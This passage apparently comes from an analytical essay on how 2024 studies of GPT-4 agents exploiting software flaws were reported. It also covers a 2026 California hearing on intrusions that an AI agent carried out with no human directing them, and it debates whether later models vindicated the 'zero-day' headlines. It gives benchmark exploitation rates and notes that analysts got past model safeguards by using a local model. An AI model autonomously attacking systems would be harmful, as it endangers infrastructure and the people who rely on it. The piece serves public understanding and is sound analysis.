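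The five conditions do not apply to a document that does not use the studies. The staff reported some of the circumstances of their own evidence, such as the reduced safeguards in the OpenAI test, and quoted no success rates. But they wrongly placed the OpenAI test in "late July", although the passage they quoted from Politico dates the intrusion to 9 to 13 July. They also wrongly described Claude Mythos Preview as a "research effort" for evaluating AI's hacking abilities, when it is the model that Anthropic evaluated.

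The witnesses did not bring up the 2024 papers either, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Guru said that Anthropic's model had "scored close to zero" on the company's own hacking tests two years earlier. That was the summer of 2024, when headlines credited GPT-4 with 87% and 53%. Both can be true because the tests were different, but a legislator who remembered the headlines would have had trouble reconciling them with Guru's account.

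Real incidents are more persuasive than a test of 15 flaws. Nobody at the hearing could call the danger hypothetical, as opponents of SB 1047 had in 2024. Jonathan Snow, of the governor's emergency services office, stressed that no human had directed the intrusions. He also pointed out that the state knew about them only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, since the intrusions fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI has brought in outside investigators, who will publish their own findings. Until they do, the public depends largely on the companies and Hugging Face for information about what happened.

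Incidents can also be harder to interpret than experiments. Everybody agreed that an AI agent had carried out the attacks in the UIUC papers, but the committees heard conflicting accounts of whether attackers had used AI to break into about 30 water systems in Minnesota at the end of July. Guru told the committees that the attacks were ordinary and that nobody knew of any use of AI in them. Later that morning Gleason, who leads research on protecting infrastructure at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, discussed the attacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states. Gleason said that, according to an industry report, the attackers had used advanced AI models to study control systems and write exploits. The legislators did not ask about the contradiction.

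Another witness, Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks, mistakenly credited OpenAI with Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The slip was minor, but it shows that even with better evidence, people can still attach a result to the wrong source, as Waters did with the titles of the UIUC papers.

Much of the witnesses' practical advice would have suited the April 2024 study. Guru said that AI can now write patches quickly, but that installing them on old systems takes a long time and often means shutting a service down. She recommended firewalls and passwords for equipment that anyone on the internet could reach. McClellan described blocking known attacks at the firewall until an organisation can install the patch. A town library that still runs Lendlib 2.0 needs this advice whether or not AI can also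 discover unreported flaws.

The hearing also gave some support to Rohlf's argument that withholding information can hurt defenders. According to Gleason, when staff at Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the staff from processing the data. They finished the work with a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines.

### "Zero-day" in later research

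Researchers still cite the UIUC papers, mostly as early steps in a line of work. In the CVE-Bench paper, Kang and his colleagues accurately describe the April agent as one that worked from known descriptions, and say the tasks in their earlier studies were too few and too narrow to represent real attacks. *CyberEvolver* cites the 2026 published version of the June study. That version kept the preprint's title, so people may see "zero-day" in a paper's reference list without ever seeing how the study defines it.

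The term "zero-day" has acquired a second technical meaning. In CVE-Bench, and in reports that use it, the term describes what the testers tell the agent. This usage is clear within that small field, and *CyberEvolver* explains it in a sentence, but elsewhere it can cause the same confusion as in June 2024, with more at stake. In 2026 OpenAI published a "zero-day" result on flaws that had been public since 2024, and Anthropic announced zero-days that no defender had ever seen. A reader who sees the word in both places has no reason to suspect that only the kind Anthropic announced would get past a fully patched system.

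Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, leaves out the qualification that the flaws were already public. The survey covers 116 papers published up to April 2026. Among the developments too recent for older surveys, Chu lists "zero-day autonomous exploitation by agent teams", which matches the title and method of the June 2024 paper. Surveys give each paper only a few words, so Chu could hardly have discussed definitions there. Chu was also unlikely to write "exploitation of undisclosed-to-the-agent flaws" instead, and the original title offers no better wording. A different title in 2024, or a change of title before the 2026 publication, could have prevented the omission.

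### Did later models prove the headlines right?

TechSpot wrote in April 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit zero-day vulnerabilities "all by itself". The claim is correct for AI models in 2026, and someone defending the headline could argue that it served readers better than the corrections did. A company that believed it would have started preparing for attacks on unknown flaws two years before Mythos Preview, while one reassured by the 7% figure would have waited. Defences take a long time to build, and preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

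The sceptical figures were also soon out of date. In April 2025 Kang told an audience that agents could exploit about 10% of realistic flaws without a description. He was right, but within ten months a model on sale was exploiting 90% of a set that included most of the same flaws. Anyone who planned around his careful figure would soon have been further from the truth than someone who believed the higher, careless one. The UIUC researchers had also identified the methods that mattered. They gave a model tools, let it act in steps, and later divided the work among several agents. They showed that a model already on the market could carry out some attacks from beginning to end, at a time when Anthropic's own tests produced scores near zero.

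The opposing view is that the headlines were claims about what GPT-4 could do in 2024, not forecasts, so nothing another model does in 2026 can make them true. Mythos Preview's discoveries do not show whether GPT-4 copied its exploits from the web, or make the 15 flaws a representative sample. Rohlf wrote that there was little evidence that the models of early 2024 could discover complex or novel flaws, and that is still a fair description of those models.

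A headline is also weak evidence for a forecast if journalists would have printed it anyway. Suppose that a reader in 2024 thought it equally likely that AI would or would not learn to find unknown flaws within two years. Suppose further that the press would have announced "GPT-4 hacks zero-days" with a probability of 0.9 if that ability was coming and 0.8 if it was not. Both numbers are invented. After seeing the headline, the reader should put the chance at

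0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

which is hardly higher than before. The real coverage suggests that the two probabilities were indeed close, because several outlets used "zero-day" for the April study, before the group itself did.

Believing a claim before it is true can also do harm. If the town library had heard in 2024 that GPT-4 was finding unknown flaws, it might have concluded that patches were useless and spent its small budget on monitoring. An attacker could then have used a published exploit to take borrowers' addresses from the catalogue, which a free update would have protected. Neglecting patches in 2024 would still have been a mistake, even though Mythos Preview arrived two years later.

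The exaggerated claim that "AI can exploit 87% of vulnerabilities" also hides the large improvement that supposedly vindicates it. Between April 2024 and early 2026, the best published result went from 87% with a description of each vulnerability and five attempts to about the same figure with no description and one attempt.

The first view is a convincing defence of the research and of the decision to publish a warning, but a much weaker defence of the headlines, because it assumes that the only alternative to a false alarm was no alarm. The Register's headline, that GPT-4 could exploit real vulnerabilities by reading security advisories, was accurate, and it gave companies a good reason to patch faster and to watch what the next models could do. The wilder headlines may have reached more people and so done more good. But the California documents from 2024 to 2026 that cite evidence of AI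 hacking do not cite the UIUC studies, so there is little sign that the extra attention led to any influence there.
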